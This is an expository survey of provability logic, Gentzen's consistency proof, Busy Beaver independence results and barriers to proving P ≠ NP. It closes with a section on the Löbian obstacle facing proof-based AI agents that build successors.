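The argument applies even to sentences that T refutes. PA refutes 2 + 2 = 5 in a few lines, but it cannot prove that 2 + 2 = 5 has no proof in PA, because a refutation rules out a proof only if PA is consistent, and PA cannot prove its own consistency.

PA can still prove many of its limits conditionally. Whenever PA proves that a sentence A implies Con(PA), it also proves "if PA is consistent, then PA does not prove A". One such A is the statement that every Goodstein sequence reaches 0.

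Consistency is not always enough. PA cannot prove "if PA is consistent, then PA does not refute Con(PA)". To refute Con(PA) is to prove □⊥, so the contrapositive is □□⊥ → □⊥. If PA proved that, then by Löb's theorem it would also prove □⊥, its own inconsistency. The condition given earlier for Gödel's sentence, the consistency of PA + Con(PA), is enough. For Rosser's sentence, the consistency of PA alone is enough here too.

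### A logic of provability

The arguments so far use only a few laws about □, and a small formal system called GL, after Gödel and Löb, collects them. Its formulas consist of letters such as p and q, the contradiction ⊥, the usual connectives and □. Cheng gives these axioms:

- every tautology of propositional logic
- □(A → B) → (□A → □B)
- □(□A → A) → □A

GL has two rules, which let us infer B from A and A → B, and □A from A. D3 (□A → □□A) is not an axiom because we can derive it by applying the last axiom to the formula "A and □A".

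In GL the formalised second theorem takes three lines. Another five prove that a consistent theory never proves a sentence unprovable.

| Line | GL proves | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | □(□⊥ → ⊥) → □⊥ | Last axiom, with ⊥ for A |
| 2 | □¬□⊥ → □⊥ | ¬□⊥ is the same as □⊥ → ⊥ |
| 3 | ¬□⊥ → ¬□¬□⊥ | Contraposition |
| 4 | ⊥ → p | Tautology |
| 5 | □⊥ → □p | Line 4, boxed and distributed |
| 6 | ¬□p → ¬□⊥ | Contraposition |
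| 7 | □¬□p → □¬□⊥ | Line 6, boxed and distributed |
| 8 | ¬□⊥ → ¬□¬□p | Lines 3 and 7 |

Line 8 is itself a conditional that PA can prove about PA.

Krister Segerberg showed in 1971 that GL proves a formula exactly when the formula is true at every node of every finite tree, whatever truth values the letters have at each node. One can therefore show that GL does not prove a formula by finding a finite tree and an assignment of truth values that make the formula false at some node. □A is true at a node if A is true at all the nodes above it. If there are no nodes above it, □A is true for every A, including ⊥.

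Take a tree with a root and one node above it. □⊥ is true at the upper node, so □□⊥ is true at the root. But □⊥ is false at the root, because ⊥ is false at the upper node. So ¬□⊥ → ¬□□⊥, the conditional about refuting Con(PA) that PA could not prove, is false at the root. The length of a formula limits the size of the trees that need to be checked, so GL is decidable.

### Solovay's theorems

In 1976 Robert Solovay proved that GL contains all the laws of this kind that PA can prove about its own provability. A translation of a formula replaces each letter with an arithmetical sentence and □ with PA's provability predicate. Solovay's first theorem states that GL proves a formula if and only if PA proves every translation of it. The theorem assumes that PA proves no false Σ₁ sentence.

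One direction follows from the derivability conditions and the formalised version of Löb's theorem. For the other, Solovay had to find a translation that is unprovable in PA for each formula that GL does not prove. He started from a finite tree whose root makes the formula false and added an extra node below the root. He described a program that starts at the extra node and searches through all proofs in PA. Whenever it finds a proof that it will not end at a particular node above its current position, it moves to that node.

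The program always moves upwards, so it can move only finitely often. In fact it never moves. If it did, it would end at a node of the original tree. It would have moved there because PA had proved that it would not end there, so PA would have proved a falsehood. PA also cannot prove, for any node in the tree, that the program will not end there, because the program would find the proof and move there.

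Each letter is then translated as "the program ends at a node where this letter is true". PA proves that if the program ends at the root, the translated formula is false. Since PA cannot rule out that the program ends at the root, it cannot prove the translated formula.

Solovay's second theorem is that the system GLS proves a formula if and only if every translation of it is true. The axioms of GLS are all theorems of GL and all formulas □A → A, and its only rule is to infer B from A and A → B. GLS cannot include the rule that infers □A from A. With that rule, the axiom □⊥ → ⊥ would give □(□⊥ → ⊥), Löb's axiom would then give □⊥, and □⊥ → ⊥ would give a contradiction. GLS is decidable too, because it proves A exactly when GL proves that A follows from the formulas □B → B for all boxed parts □B of A.

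| Formula | Meaning for PA | PA proves every translation (GL) | Every translation is true (GLS) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ¬□⊥ → ¬□¬□⊥ | If PA is consistent, it does not prove Con(PA) | Yes | Yes |
| ¬□⊥ → ¬□□⊥ | If PA is consistent, it does not refute Con(PA) | No | Yes |
| ¬□⊥ | PA is consistent | No | Yes |
| ¬□¬□⊥ | PA does not prove Con(PA) | No | Yes |
| □p → p | What PA proves is true | No | Yes |
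| p → □p | PA proves every truth | No | No |

Together the two logics completely describe the limits expressible with □ and the propositional connectives. For any formula built from these symbols, a program can determine whether it is a law that PA proves, a true law that PA cannot prove, or not a law. GL is also the logic of much stronger theories, including Zermelo–Fraenkel set theory (ZF), provided they prove no false Σ₁ sentences. Strengthening the axioms within this condition changes which sentences are unprovable, but not these general laws.

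Provability logic does not show which individual sentences are unprovable, because its letter p can stand for any sentence, whether the statement about Goodstein sequences or 1 + 1 = 2. Its box symbol means "Peano arithmetic (PA) proves" and does not distinguish short proofs from long ones. When quantifiers are added, the laws can no longer be fully listed. Valery Vardanyan proved in 1986 that no program can list the quantified modal formulas whose translations are all provable in PA. Other provability predicates, such as Rosser's, obey different laws.

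### Proving the limits from outside

Another theory can prove outright that PA does not prove Con(PA). The only substantial assumption it needs is Con(PA) itself, because a weak arithmetic already proves that the two statements are equivalent. The formalised second theorem shows that if PA is consistent, it does not prove Con(PA). Conversely, if PA does not prove Con(PA), it is consistent, because an inconsistent theory proves everything.

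The outside theory can otherwise be weak, since it only has to prove the derivability conditions for the theory being studied. Elementary arithmetic is enough. It has no axioms about sets and only a small part of PA's induction, but with Con(ZF) as an extra axiom, it proves that ZF does not prove Con(ZF).

This only moves the problem, however, since the extra axiom assumes the consistency that was in doubt. If we add Con(PA) to PA, the new theory proves that PA is limited, but it cannot prove its own consistency or any of its own limits. GL expresses the resulting series of assumptions compactly:

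- ¬□⊥ means that PA is consistent.
- ¬□□⊥ means that PA + Con(PA) is consistent.
- ¬□□□⊥ means that the theory obtained by repeating this step once more is consistent.

Each of these sentences implies the one before it. GL proves none of the converses, but GLS proves all of them because they are true. Turing's and Feferman's progressions extend the series past the finite stages, but no consistent stage proves its own consistency.

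A proof that a system is consistent can be more convincing than adding its consistency as an axiom, if the proof uses a principle that someone has separate reasons to accept. Gentzen's consistency proof for Peano arithmetic (PA) is the standard example.

### Gentzen's proof

Gentzen's proof needs only primitive recursive arithmetic and one additional principle. Primitive recursive arithmetic deals with functions defined by simple recursions and allows induction only for properties stated without quantifiers. The additional principle extends this induction to an order of length ε₀, the limit of the ordinals ω, ω^ω, ω^(ω^ω) and so on. Each ordinal below ε₀ has a finite notation, such as ω^(ω+1) + ω·3 + 2, and a program can determine which of two notations represents the larger ordinal.

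The argument has four steps:

1. Assign an ordinal below ε₀ to every proof in PA.
2. Give a mechanical procedure that turns any proof of a contradiction into another one with a smaller ordinal.
3. Repeating the procedure would produce an infinite descending sequence of ordinals below ε₀.
4. No such sequence exists, so PA proves no contradiction.

The first two steps are intricate but elementary, and the last one requires the additional principle. A smaller order shows why the principle is plausible. Ordinals below ω² have the form ω·a + b, where a and b are natural numbers. In a descending sequence, b can fall only finitely many times while a stays the same. When a falls, b can take any value, but a can fall only finitely many times, so the sequence must end.

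PA can prove the induction principle up to ω, up to ω^ω and up to every later ordinal in the series, with a separate proof for each. It cannot prove the principle up to ε₀, because if it could, it could also carry out Gentzen's argument and prove Con(PA). Induction up to ε₀ also implies that every Goodstein sequence reaches 0. In 1982, Laurence Kirby and Jeff Paris used Gentzen's work to show that PA cannot prove this result about Goodstein sequences.

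Logicians disagreed about how much Gentzen's proof achieves. Hermann Weyl wrote in 1946 that Gentzen had gone beyond Hilbert's limits by treating reasoning about infinite ordinals as evident. Kleene wrote in 1952 that it was a matter of individual judgement whether induction up to ε₀ belonged to the elementary methods Hilbert had in mind. Bernays doubted that Hilbert was right to allow only elementary methods and thought constructive methods would be enough.

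Gentzen's theory does not prove its own consistency either, so the regress continues. But the theory lacks PA's induction for complicated formulas, so someone who doubts that induction can accept the theory without begging the question. The proof should persuade anyone who finds it more evident that these sequences end than that PA is consistent, but it adds little for someone who finds the two equally evident.

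### The Busy Beaver numbers

These results also apply to questions about particular small machines. In 1962 Tibor Radó considered Turing machines with n states that read and write only 0 and 1 and start on a tape full of 0s. S(n) is the largest number of steps taken by any such machine that halts. S(n) always exists because there are finitely many machines with n states, but no program can compute it for every n. Such a program could decide whether a machine halts by running it for S(n) steps, because a machine still running after that never halts.

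| States | S(n) |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 6 |
| 3 | 21 |
| 4 | 107 |
| 5 | 47,176,870 |
| 6 | Unknown, but more than 2↑↑↑5 |

The number 2↑↑↑5 is a tower of exponents made of twos, and the tower's height is the value of another tower of 65,536 twos.

*Determination of the fifth Busy Beaver value* (Blanchard, Briggs and colleagues, 2025) proves the value for five states with the proof assistant Coq, now called Rocq. The proof settles whether each of 181,385,789 machines halts. General methods handled all but 13, which needed individual proofs. One of the 13 enters an endless loop only after more than 5.41 × 10⁵¹ steps. According to BusyBeaverWiki's *TMBR* (2026), contributors finished translating the proof into Lean in July 2026.

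The six-state case is much harder. BusyBeaverWiki's *BB(6)* reports that 608 machines remained undecided on 30 October 2026, counting equivalent machines once. One of them, Antihydra, starts from 8 and repeatedly replaces a number x by 3x/2, rounded down, giving 8, 12, 18, 27, 40 and so on. It halts only if, at some point, the odd numbers so far outnumber the even ones by more than two to one. If odd and even numbers occur as randomly as heads and tails, it almost certainly runs forever, but nobody has proved that it does. The problem resembles the Collatz conjecture, an open question about repeatedly halving or tripling numbers. This difficulty does not show that set theory cannot settle whether Antihydra halts.

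For some larger machines, there is a proof that ZF cannot show they run forever if ZF is consistent. One can build a machine that goes through all proofs in ZF and halts if it finds a contradiction. BusyBeaverWiki's *Logical independence* lists such a machine with 215 states, which Vladimir Reshetnikov found on 21 October 2026, and links to a Rocq file that verifies it.

Suppose that ZF is consistent and proves S(215) = b for some particular number b.

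1. The machine never halts, so it is still running after b steps.
2. ZF can prove this by reproducing the b steps.
3. Since ZF also proves that no 215-state machine halts after more than b steps, it proves that this machine never halts.
4. ZF therefore proves Con(ZF), so it is inconsistent, contrary to the assumption.

If ZF is consistent, it therefore cannot prove that S(215) equals any particular number, although it does prove that S(215) exists. The argument uses b only as an upper bound, so ZF cannot prove any particular upper bound either. The same is true for every larger number of states, because a bound for larger machines is also a bound for smaller ones.

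A theorem of Shoenfield's implies that ZFC, which adds the axiom of choice to ZF, can prove that a machine runs forever only if ZF can. ZFC therefore also fails at 215 states, and so does PA, since ZF proves everything that PA proves about these machines.

The record has fallen quickly. Adam Yedidia and Scott Aaronson built the first explicit machine in 2016, with 7,910 states. Their result assumed the consistency of a system stronger than ZFC, as Aaronson notes in *Life, blogging, and the Busy Beaver function go on*. Stefan O'Rear soon reached 748 states, and Andrew Wade reached 432 in August 2025. Four more improvements in October 2026 brought the number down to 215.

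The smallest number of states n for which ZF cannot prove the value of S(n) is therefore between 6 and 215. The lower bound holds because ZF can prove the value of S(5). The proof of that value was written in Rocq, which is stronger than ZF, but according to BusyBeaverWiki it uses no method that ZF lacks. Aaronson has conjectured that ZF cannot prove the value of S(20) and that PA cannot prove the value of S(10).

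ZF cannot prove that it proves no value for S(215). To do so, it would have to prove that sentences such as S(215) = 1000 have no proof in ZF, and even one such result would give a proof of Con(ZF). ZF does prove the conditional "if ZF is consistent, then ZF proves no value for S(215)". Elementary arithmetic with Con(ZF) as an axiom proves the conclusion of that conditional.

Aaronson credits Oscar Cunningham with the observation that if b is the true value of S(215), then PA with S(215) = b as an axiom proves Con(ZF). PA can prove that the 215-state machine, which halts only if ZF is inconsistent, has not halted after b steps, and the axiom then implies that it never will. But nobody could establish that b is the true value without first establishing that this machine runs forever, and so that ZF is consistent.

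Stronger set theories have the same limit at a larger number of states. ZFC with the axiom that there are arbitrarily large subtle cardinals, a kind of very large infinite number, proves that ZF is consistent and therefore that ZF cannot determine S(215). In February 2026 Matthew House built a 493-state machine for this stronger theory. If the theory is consistent, it can neither determine S(493) nor prove that it cannot.

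## Limits on efficient reasoning that known methods cannot prove

The theorems so far concern what a theory can prove with proofs of any length. But even when a proof exists, finding it could be infeasible. Gödel (1956) raised this problem in a letter, *Kurt Gödel to John von Neumann*. He described a machine that takes a formula of first-order logic and a number n, and determines whether the formula has a proof n symbols long. He wanted to know how fast the number of steps grows with n for the best such machine.

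The undecidability of logic does not rule out this machine, because it could try all strings of n symbols. But with an alphabet of 50 symbols, there are about 8 × 10¹⁶⁹ strings of length 100. Gödel pointed out that if the best machine needed only about n or n² steps, it could replace mathematicians' thinking about yes-or-no questions. They would choose n so large that if the machine found nothing, further thought about the problem would be pointless. He considered such speed quite possible. He expected that generalising the undecidability proof would give only a lower bound proportional to n, which would be no obstacle in practice.

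Urquhart suggests in *Von Neumann, Gödel and complexity theory* that this was the first formulation of the P versus NP problem. A yes-or-no problem is in P if a program can solve it in polynomial time, meaning the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the input's length. It is in NP if a program can check a proposed certificate in polynomial time, and a valid certificate exists exactly when the answer is "yes". Gödel's problem is in NP if we count n as part of the input's length, because the proof is the certificate. If P = NP, a machine could also find the proof in polynomial time, building it symbol by symbol and asking at each point whether some proof of length n starts with the symbols chosen so far.

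Gödel's problem is also as hard as any problem in NP. In the early 1970s Stephen Cook and Leonid Levin proved this for satisfiability, the question of whether some choice of truth values makes a propositional formula true. A fast proof finder would also solve satisfiability quickly. We can turn a formula φ with letters p₁, …, pₖ into the first-order sentence "if T(a) and not T(b), then there are x₁, …, xₖ for which φ holds with T(xᵢ) in place of each pᵢ". If φ is satisfiable, this sentence has a short proof using a for the true letters and b for the false ones. If φ is not satisfiable, the sentence is false in a structure containing only a and b, so it has no proof. Gödel's machine can therefore run in polynomial time if and only if P = NP.

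Most researchers expect that P ≠ NP, but as of December 2026 no proof has been accepted. In Computational Complexity's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026), the complexity theorist Lance Fortnow writes that P = NP would give an algorithm for finding a needle in a mostly unstructured haystack. He finds that implausible but concedes that this is not a proof.

The exponential time hypothesis is a stronger claim than P ≠ NP. It states that, for some c > 0, every algorithm for a restricted form of satisfiability called 3-SAT needs 2^(cn) steps on formulas with n letters. Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) reports that OpenAI announced an algorithm in October whose exponent is proportional to n · log log n / √(log n). Fortnow had not verified the proof but thought it safe to assume that the hypothesis is false. The new exponent eventually falls below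 cn for every c > 0, but very slowly. Ignoring the constant factor, it is still about 0.97 million when n is a million. The running time also exceeds every polynomial, so the result does not show that P = NP. Aaronson (2026), in *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen*, reports that the result lowered his confidence in P ≠ NP from 97% to 95%.

### Relativization

To prove P ≠ NP, one must show that NP contains a problem that no polynomial-time program can solve. The obvious method, Turing's diagonal argument with a time limit, does prove some limits. For example, it shows that programs allowed n³ steps can solve problems that programs allowed n² steps cannot. But in 1975 Theodore Baker, John Gill and Robert Solovay showed that this method cannot settle P versus NP without some further idea.

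The diagonal argument only needs to run programs, so it still works if every program can consult the same oracle. Proofs that still hold after this change are said to relativize. Baker, Gill and Solovay described one oracle that makes P equal to NP and another that makes them different.

Oracle A answers every question that a program could settle with a polynomial amount of memory and unlimited time. If a polynomial-time program can check a problem's certificates using A, then a program without A can solve that problem in polynomial memory. It tries the certificates one after another, reusing the same memory, and works out A's answers itself. A single question to A therefore settles the problem, so P equals NP for programs with this oracle.

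Oracle B answers only whether a given string belongs to a set B, and the problem is whether B contains a string of n bits. Such a string is a certificate, so the problem is in NP for programs that can use B. To keep it out of P, we build B in stages, one for each polynomial-time program:

1. Choose n larger than the length of any string considered so far, and so large that the program has no time to ask about all 2ⁿ strings of n bits.
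2. Run the program on an input of length n, answering "no" whenever it asks about a string that earlier stages did not settle.
3. If the program answers "yes", leave all strings of n bits out of B. If it answers "no", add one that it did not ask about.

Every program then gives at least one wrong answer. A relativizing proof that P ≠ NP would also apply to programs with oracle A, where P = NP, and a relativizing proof that P = NP would also apply to programs with oracle B, where P ≠ NP. Complexity theorists call such theorems barriers. Computational Complexity's *AI, Math, the document-drop. Non-Tech Thoughts* (2026) contrasts this theorem with the informal remarks in many papers that their methods cannot be extended.

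### Natural proofs

Researchers therefore turned to Boolean circuits, whose structure they could analyse directly. A circuit is a network of AND, OR and NOT gates, and its size is the number of gates. Any polynomial-time program can be converted into circuits of polynomial size, one for each input length. Showing that some problem in NP has no such circuits would thus prove P ≠ NP.

In 1994 Alexander Razborov and Steven Rudich identified a pattern in the circuit lower bounds known at the time. The proofs used a property that the hard function has and that functions with small circuits lack. A property of this kind is natural if it meets three conditions:

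- Constructivity: given the table of a function's 2ⁿ values, a program can check the property in time polynomial in the size of the table.
- Largeness: for some constant c, at least a fraction 2^(−cn) of all functions of n bits have the property.
- Usefulness: for large n, no function with circuits of polynomial size has the property.

An example with a more limited kind of usefulness comes from circuits of constant depth, in which the number of gates between input and output stays the same as n grows. If such a circuit has polynomial size, one can make its output constant by fixing most of its inputs and leaving a certain number free. The parity function, which tells whether the number of 1s is odd, never becomes constant while any input is free. Parity therefore has a property that these circuits lack, which is that no such choice of fixed inputs makes the function constant. A program can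 check for this property by trying at most 3ⁿ choices, and almost every function has it.

Razborov and Rudich proved that no natural property works against all circuits of polynomial size, if strong pseudorandom functions exist. Each of these functions has a small circuit and is determined by a secret key of k bits. For some ε > 0, no test that takes 2^(k^ε) steps can reliably distinguish a function with a random key from one whose values are all chosen at random. Researchers had candidates for such functions based on the difficulty of factoring large numbers.

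A natural property would provide such a test. If the key has n^(2/ε) bits, the functions must withstand tests of 2^(n²) steps, but checking the property takes only 2^(dn) steps for some constant d. The pseudorandom functions never have the property because their circuits are small, whereas random functions have it with probability at least 2^(−cn). The test would detect this difference, which would contradict the assumption.

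The assumption implies P ≠ NP, because if P = NP, a program could quickly find a key that fits the observed values. Someone who doubts that P ≠ NP therefore has no reason to accept the barrier. Aaronson (2026), in *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT*, expects new algorithms to break some cryptosystems now in use, but the assumption could still be true, since the barrier needs only one secure family of functions. The new algorithm for 3-SAT does not refute the assumption either, because its running time eventually exceeds 2^(n^0.99).

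### Algebrization

Some proofs from around 1990 avoid relativization by turning logical formulas into polynomials. "x and y" becomes xy, and "not x" becomes 1 − x. The polynomial agrees with the formula when every input is 0 or 1, but one can also evaluate it at other numbers, which gives information that running a program does not. For example, "exactly one of x and y" becomes x + y − 2xy, which equals −7 at x = 2 and y = 3.

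In 2008 Scott Aaronson and Avi Wigderson showed that this technique is still not enough. They compare two classes of problems by giving one an oracle A and the other a low-degree polynomial Ã that agrees with A on inputs of 0s and 1s. To show that one class includes another, they give Ã to the larger class. To show that the classes differ, they give it to the class with the supposedly harder problem. A result algebrizes if it holds for every such A and Ã.

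The main results that used polynomials to get around the relativization barrier do algebrize. But Aaronson and Wigderson found an oracle A, with a low-degree polynomial extension Ã, for which NP with Ã is contained in P with A, and another such pair for which NP with A is not contained in P with Ã. So no algebrizing proof can settle P versus NP in either direction. This barrier covers many arguments that combine polynomials with diagonalization, including some that avoid both the relativization and natural proofs barriers.

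### Proofs that get past the barriers

A barrier rules out proofs that have certain features. It is not evidence that P = NP, and it does not show that P ≠ NP is unprovable. In 2011 Ryan Williams published a lower bound that gets past all three barriers. He proved that some problem in NEXP has no polynomial-size ACC circuits. NEXP is like NP but allows certificates of exponential length and exponential time to check them. ACC circuits have constant depth, and besides the usual gates they may use gates that test whether the number of 1s among their inputs is divisible by a fixed number.

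Williams started from an algorithm that determines whether an ACC circuit ever outputs 1, slightly faster than by trying all 2ⁿ inputs. The proof then goes by contradiction:

1. Suppose that every problem in NEXP has small ACC circuits. An earlier theorem then implies that "yes" answers have certificates that small circuits can describe, even though the certificates are exponentially long.
2. Guess the circuit that describes the certificate. Another ACC circuit can search for an error in this certificate, and the fast algorithm determines whether it finds one.
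3. Certificates would then make it possible to solve every problem that nondeterministic programs can solve in 2ⁿ steps in noticeably fewer than 2ⁿ steps.
4. A diagonal argument shows that this is impossible.

The fast algorithm depends on the structure of ACC circuits, so the proof neither relativizes nor algebrizes. It also avoids the natural proofs barrier, because the diagonal argument produces a particular hard problem rather than a property that many functions share. The result is still far from P ≠ NP, because NEXP is much larger than NP and ACC circuits are much more limited than general ones.

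In November 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI each released a proof of VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic analogue of P ≠ NP that Leslie Valiant proposed in 1979. Both proofs also combine diagonalization with other techniques. The conjecture concerns the permanent of a matrix, which has the same formula as the determinant but without the minus signs. Computational Complexity's *VP ≠ VNP* (2026) reports Anthropic's bound that circuits of additions and multiplications need size 2^(Ω((log n)^(4/3))) to compute the permanent of an n × n matrix, where the Ω hides a constant factor in the exponent. This grows faster than any polynomial, but much more slowly than 2ⁿ. Aaronson expects that the diagonal step lets both proofs avoid the natural proofs barrier. Both come with formalizations in Lean, but Root.cz's *OpenAI a Anthropic předložily důkazy 47 let staré hypotézy VP ≠ VNP* noted that no full review by human mathematicians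 had been documented.

Even if the proofs are correct, they do not imply that P ≠ NP. Fortnow explains that algebraic circuits may be much weaker than Boolean ones. For example, a randomized program can quickly tell whether a small algebraic circuit of this kind computes a nonzero polynomial, but the corresponding question for Boolean circuits is NP-complete even when they have only two layers of gates. After these results, Aaronson wrote that he felt for the first time that a proof of P ≠ NP was not far away, but Fortnow does not expect to see one in his lifetime.

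### What weak arithmetics cannot prove

The barriers apply to informal classes of methods. *Meta-Mathematics of Algebraic Complexity* (2026) distinguishes them from a second approach, which is to fix a formal theory and ask whether it proves a given lower bound. The theories are usually fragments of PA called bounded arithmetic, which restrict induction to properties of limited computational complexity. In Cook's theory PV, for example, induction applies only to properties that a program can check in polynomial time.

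Razborov began this line of research in 1995. In 2021 Ján Pich and Rahul Santhanam proved that PV cannot prove certain strong lower bounds that separate NP from coNP, the class of problems whose "no" answers have easily checked certificates. The bounds are strong in that even circuits of nearly exponential size would fail on a substantial share of inputs.

The proof uses a method of Jan Krajíček's. Suppose that PV proves such a bound for some function f. PV's proof would then yield an efficient procedure that looks for an input on which a given circuit fails to compute f. If a suggested input is wrong, the procedure receives a counterexample and tries again, for a limited number of rounds. Applying the procedure to specially designed circuits yields a new circuit that computes f on more inputs than the bound allows, so the bound would be false. Since PV proves only true statements, it cannot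 prove the bound.

Jiatu Li and Igor Oliveira extended this to APC₁, a theory that adds approximate counting to PV, in *Unprovability of Strong Complexity Lower Bounds in Bounded Arithmetic* (2023). They showed that APC₁ cannot prove a strong lower bound for circuits that solve problems defined by three alternating quantifiers over short strings, starting with "there is". The lower bound is that some problems defined in the same way, but starting with "every", are hard on average for these circuits, even when the circuits have nearly exponential size.

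These theorems do not depend on unproved assumptions, and they hold whether the lower bounds are true or false. But they concern statements much stronger than P ≠ NP. A theory that cannot prove the stronger statement may still prove the weaker one, and nobody has shown that PV cannot prove P ≠ NP. Mathematicians can also use stronger axioms.

Related work concerns the length of proofs in propositional logic. For a fixed function of n bits and a fixed size s, a propositional formula can express "no circuit of size s computes this function". If this statement is true, the formula is a tautology, so any complete proof system proves it, but the proof may be extremely long. Razborov showed in 2015 that one restricted system has no efficient proofs of any superpolynomial circuit lower bound. He and Krajíček are associated with the conjecture that the same is true of Extended Frege, which is ordinary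 propositional logic that allows abbreviations.

Some proof system gives every tautology a short proof if and only if NP = coNP. A travelling-salesman problem shows the difference between certifying that a tour of a given length exists and certifying that no shorter one does. Eurasia Review's *Can AI Really Find The Best Answer?* recounts that Keld Helsgaun found a tour of 24,978 places in Sweden in March 2003. Anyone could check its length, but proving that no tour was shorter took until May 2004 and the equivalent of about 85 years of processing on one computer.

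*The Proof Analysis Problem* (2025) applies this question to lower bounds on the length of proofs in Resolution, a simple system whose only rule infers "A or B" from "A or p" and "B or not p". Unless NP = coNP, no proof system can efficiently prove every true statement of the form "this formula has no short Resolution proof". For a suitably strong proof system, some formulas require exponentially long Resolution proofs, but the system cannot efficiently prove even a slightly less than quadratic lower bound on the length of those proofs.

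Shai Ben-David and Shai Halevi observed in the early 1990s that if P ≠ NP is unprovable in a theory as strong as PA with all true Π₁ sentences, then satisfiability must be easy to decide on inputs up to some very large length. Let g be any computable function that PA proves to be defined everywhere, however fast it grows. Consider the claim that for every k, each program with a code up to k fails on some input of length at most g(k), either by answering incorrectly or by taking more than about nᵏ steps on an input of length n. This is a Π₁ sentence, since a program can check it for each k, and it implies P ≠ NP. If P ≠ NP is unprovable in the theory, the claim must therefore be false, so for some k, a program with a code up to k correctly decides satisfiability in about nᵏ steps on every input of length at most g(k).

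If the claim were true for even one such g, the theory would have it as an axiom and so would prove P ≠ NP. So if the theory does not prove P ≠ NP, the claim is false for every such g. This means that for each g there is a k and a program with a code up to k that solves satisfiability within about nᵏ steps on all inputs up to length g(k). Since g(k) could be a tower of k twos, such a program would work on inputs far longer than any that matter in practice. PA alone could still fail to prove P ≠ NP for a less surprising reason, which is that the proof needs a true Π₁ sentence that PA cannot prove.

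## The Löbian obstacle for agents that build successors

Löb's theorem also limits what a program can conclude about another program that reasons in the same theory. This matters for an artificial agent that can rewrite its own code or build a replacement, because it has to judge whether the new version will still serve its goal. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff studied a simple agent of this kind, which acts only on proofs, in *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI (OPFAI #2)* (2013). They call an agent "tiling" if it approves the construction of agents very similar to itself, so that the design can repeat like a tile on a floor. In the most straightforward version of their model, Löb's theorem prevents the agent from giving this approval, a difficulty known as the Löbian obstacle.

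### An agent that acts only on proofs

Let T be a consistent, effectively axiomatized theory that contains PA and can describe the agent and its surroundings. The agent has a goal G, for example "the reservoir never overflows". It performs an action only after finding a proof in T that the action leads to G.

One of the agent's options is to build a successor that follows the same rule with the same theory. The successor may be much faster at finding proofs, so the agent cannot predict what the successor will do. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff therefore ask for a general argument that covers all the successor's possible actions without predicting any of them. They call this requirement the Vingean principle.

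Let P(b) mean "the successor performs action b", and let □ stand for provability in T. The natural argument for building the successor has four steps:

1. Once built, the successor will perform some action b.
2. It acts only on proofs, so □(P(b) → G).
3. Therefore P(b) → G.
4. Since the successor performs b, G follows.

The agent can establish the first two steps by studying the successor's design. Step 3 needs a further premise, which is that what T proves about b is true:

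□(P(b) → G) → (P(b) → G)

By Löb's theorem, T proves this for a particular action b only if it already proves P(b) → G. The agent would therefore have to check b for itself, without help from the successor's proof. An agent that had to check every action open to its successor would gain little by building one.

Adding the missing premise to T for every action would be dangerous. If both agents used the enlarged theory, it would prove P(b) → G for every b, including "open the inlet and leave it open". The successor could find that proof, and its rule would then permit the action.

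The problem arises even if the second program only proves theorems. Weaver (2013), in *Paradoxes of Rational Agency and Formal Systems That Verify Their Own Soundness*, describes an agent that may act once it has proved a sentence A. Its assistant, which also reasons in T, reports a proof of A. The agent can conclude that A is provable, but to conclude A it must check the proof line by line, even though it knows the check will succeed. If the proof is too long to check, the agent can never act.

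Proof-based agents also face a different limit, which is that some safe designs have no proof of safety. *The Self-Improvement Problem* (Moser, Frolov and colleagues, 2026) shows that any sound proof-checking procedure misses infinitely many improvements, because a program can list the provable ones but not all the true ones. A designer could accept that loss and use only the provable improvements. The Löbian obstacle is more troublesome because it affects even an exact copy of the agent.

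### Successors with weaker theories

The agent can approve a successor that uses a weaker theory. Let T₀ be the original theory, and let each Tₙ₊₁ add uniform reflection for Tₙ, which says that what Tₙ proves is true. An agent with T₅ can then carry out step 3 for a successor with T₄, which can do the same for a successor with T₃. After five generations, the agent has T₀, and the series contains no weaker theory for its successor.

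Starting with a stronger theory only postpones this. A theory that combines all the Tₙ can approve a successor with T₁₀₀₀, but that successor has only a thousand generations left. Indexing the theories by larger ordinals does not help either, because every descending sequence of ordinals is finite. Later agents can also prove less. If T₀ is PA, for example, T₁ proves that every Goodstein sequence reaches 0, but T₀ does not.

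One could try to avoid the descent with an endless series of theories U₀, U₁, U₂ and so on. Each contains PA and has axioms saying that what the next theory proves is true. No theory in the series has an axiom about itself, but Löb's theorem still makes them all inconsistent:

1. Suppose that PA proves "every Uₙ is inconsistent".
2. Each Uₙ contains PA, so it proves that Uₙ₊₁ proves 0 = 1.
3. By its own axioms, Uₙ then proves 0 = 1, so every Uₙ is inconsistent.
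4. PA can carry out this reasoning, so it proves "if PA proves that every Uₙ is inconsistent, then every Uₙ is inconsistent".
5. By Löb's theorem, PA proves that every Uₙ is inconsistent.

Relaxing the rule for action can fail just as badly. Suppose we call an action acceptable if it is safe or if T proves that it is acceptable. T can prove from this definition that if an action is provably acceptable, it is acceptable. By Löb's theorem, T therefore proves that every action is acceptable, even unsafe ones.

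### Two constructions from 2013

Yudkowsky and Herreshoff found two ways to build an endless chain of agents whose theories never fall below a fixed strength. One way is to repair the series U₀, U₁, U₂ by weakening the axioms of Uₙ to "if n does not code a proof of a contradiction in ZF, then what Uₙ₊₁ proves is true".

If ZF is consistent, every number passes this test, and PA can check each one separately. Each Uₙ therefore still proves that Uₙ₊₁'s theorems are true, so an agent that uses Uₙ can approve a successor that uses Uₙ₊₁. But PA cannot prove that all numbers pass, so it cannot reproduce the first three steps of the argument for inconsistency, and the fourth step fails. The proof that U₀ is consistent uses a theory slightly stronger than PA. If U₀ were inconsistent, we could use this theory to trace the error to U₁, then to U₂ and so on, which would show that every number passes.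 The theory would then prove that ZF is consistent, which it is too weak to do.

However, every Uₙ proves that ZF is inconsistent. Suppose PA proves that they all do. Then, within Uₙ, assuming that ZF is consistent and applying the axiom to Uₙ₊₁ leads to the conclusion that ZF is inconsistent. This contradiction shows that each Uₙ refutes the consistency of ZF, and Löb's theorem removes the supposition about PA, as before. The agents can rely on their successors only because they hold a belief that is false if ZF is consistent.

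Abram Demski and Scott Garrabrant write in *Embedded Agency* (2019) that agents that trust their future selves because they trust their own reasoning are inconsistent, while agents that trust their future selves without a reason tend to be consistent but unsound. An agent of the second kind may put off a task forever, a problem called the procrastination paradox. If its goal is that someone eventually presses a button, it can leave this to its successor, which can leave it to the next one, and nobody ever presses it.

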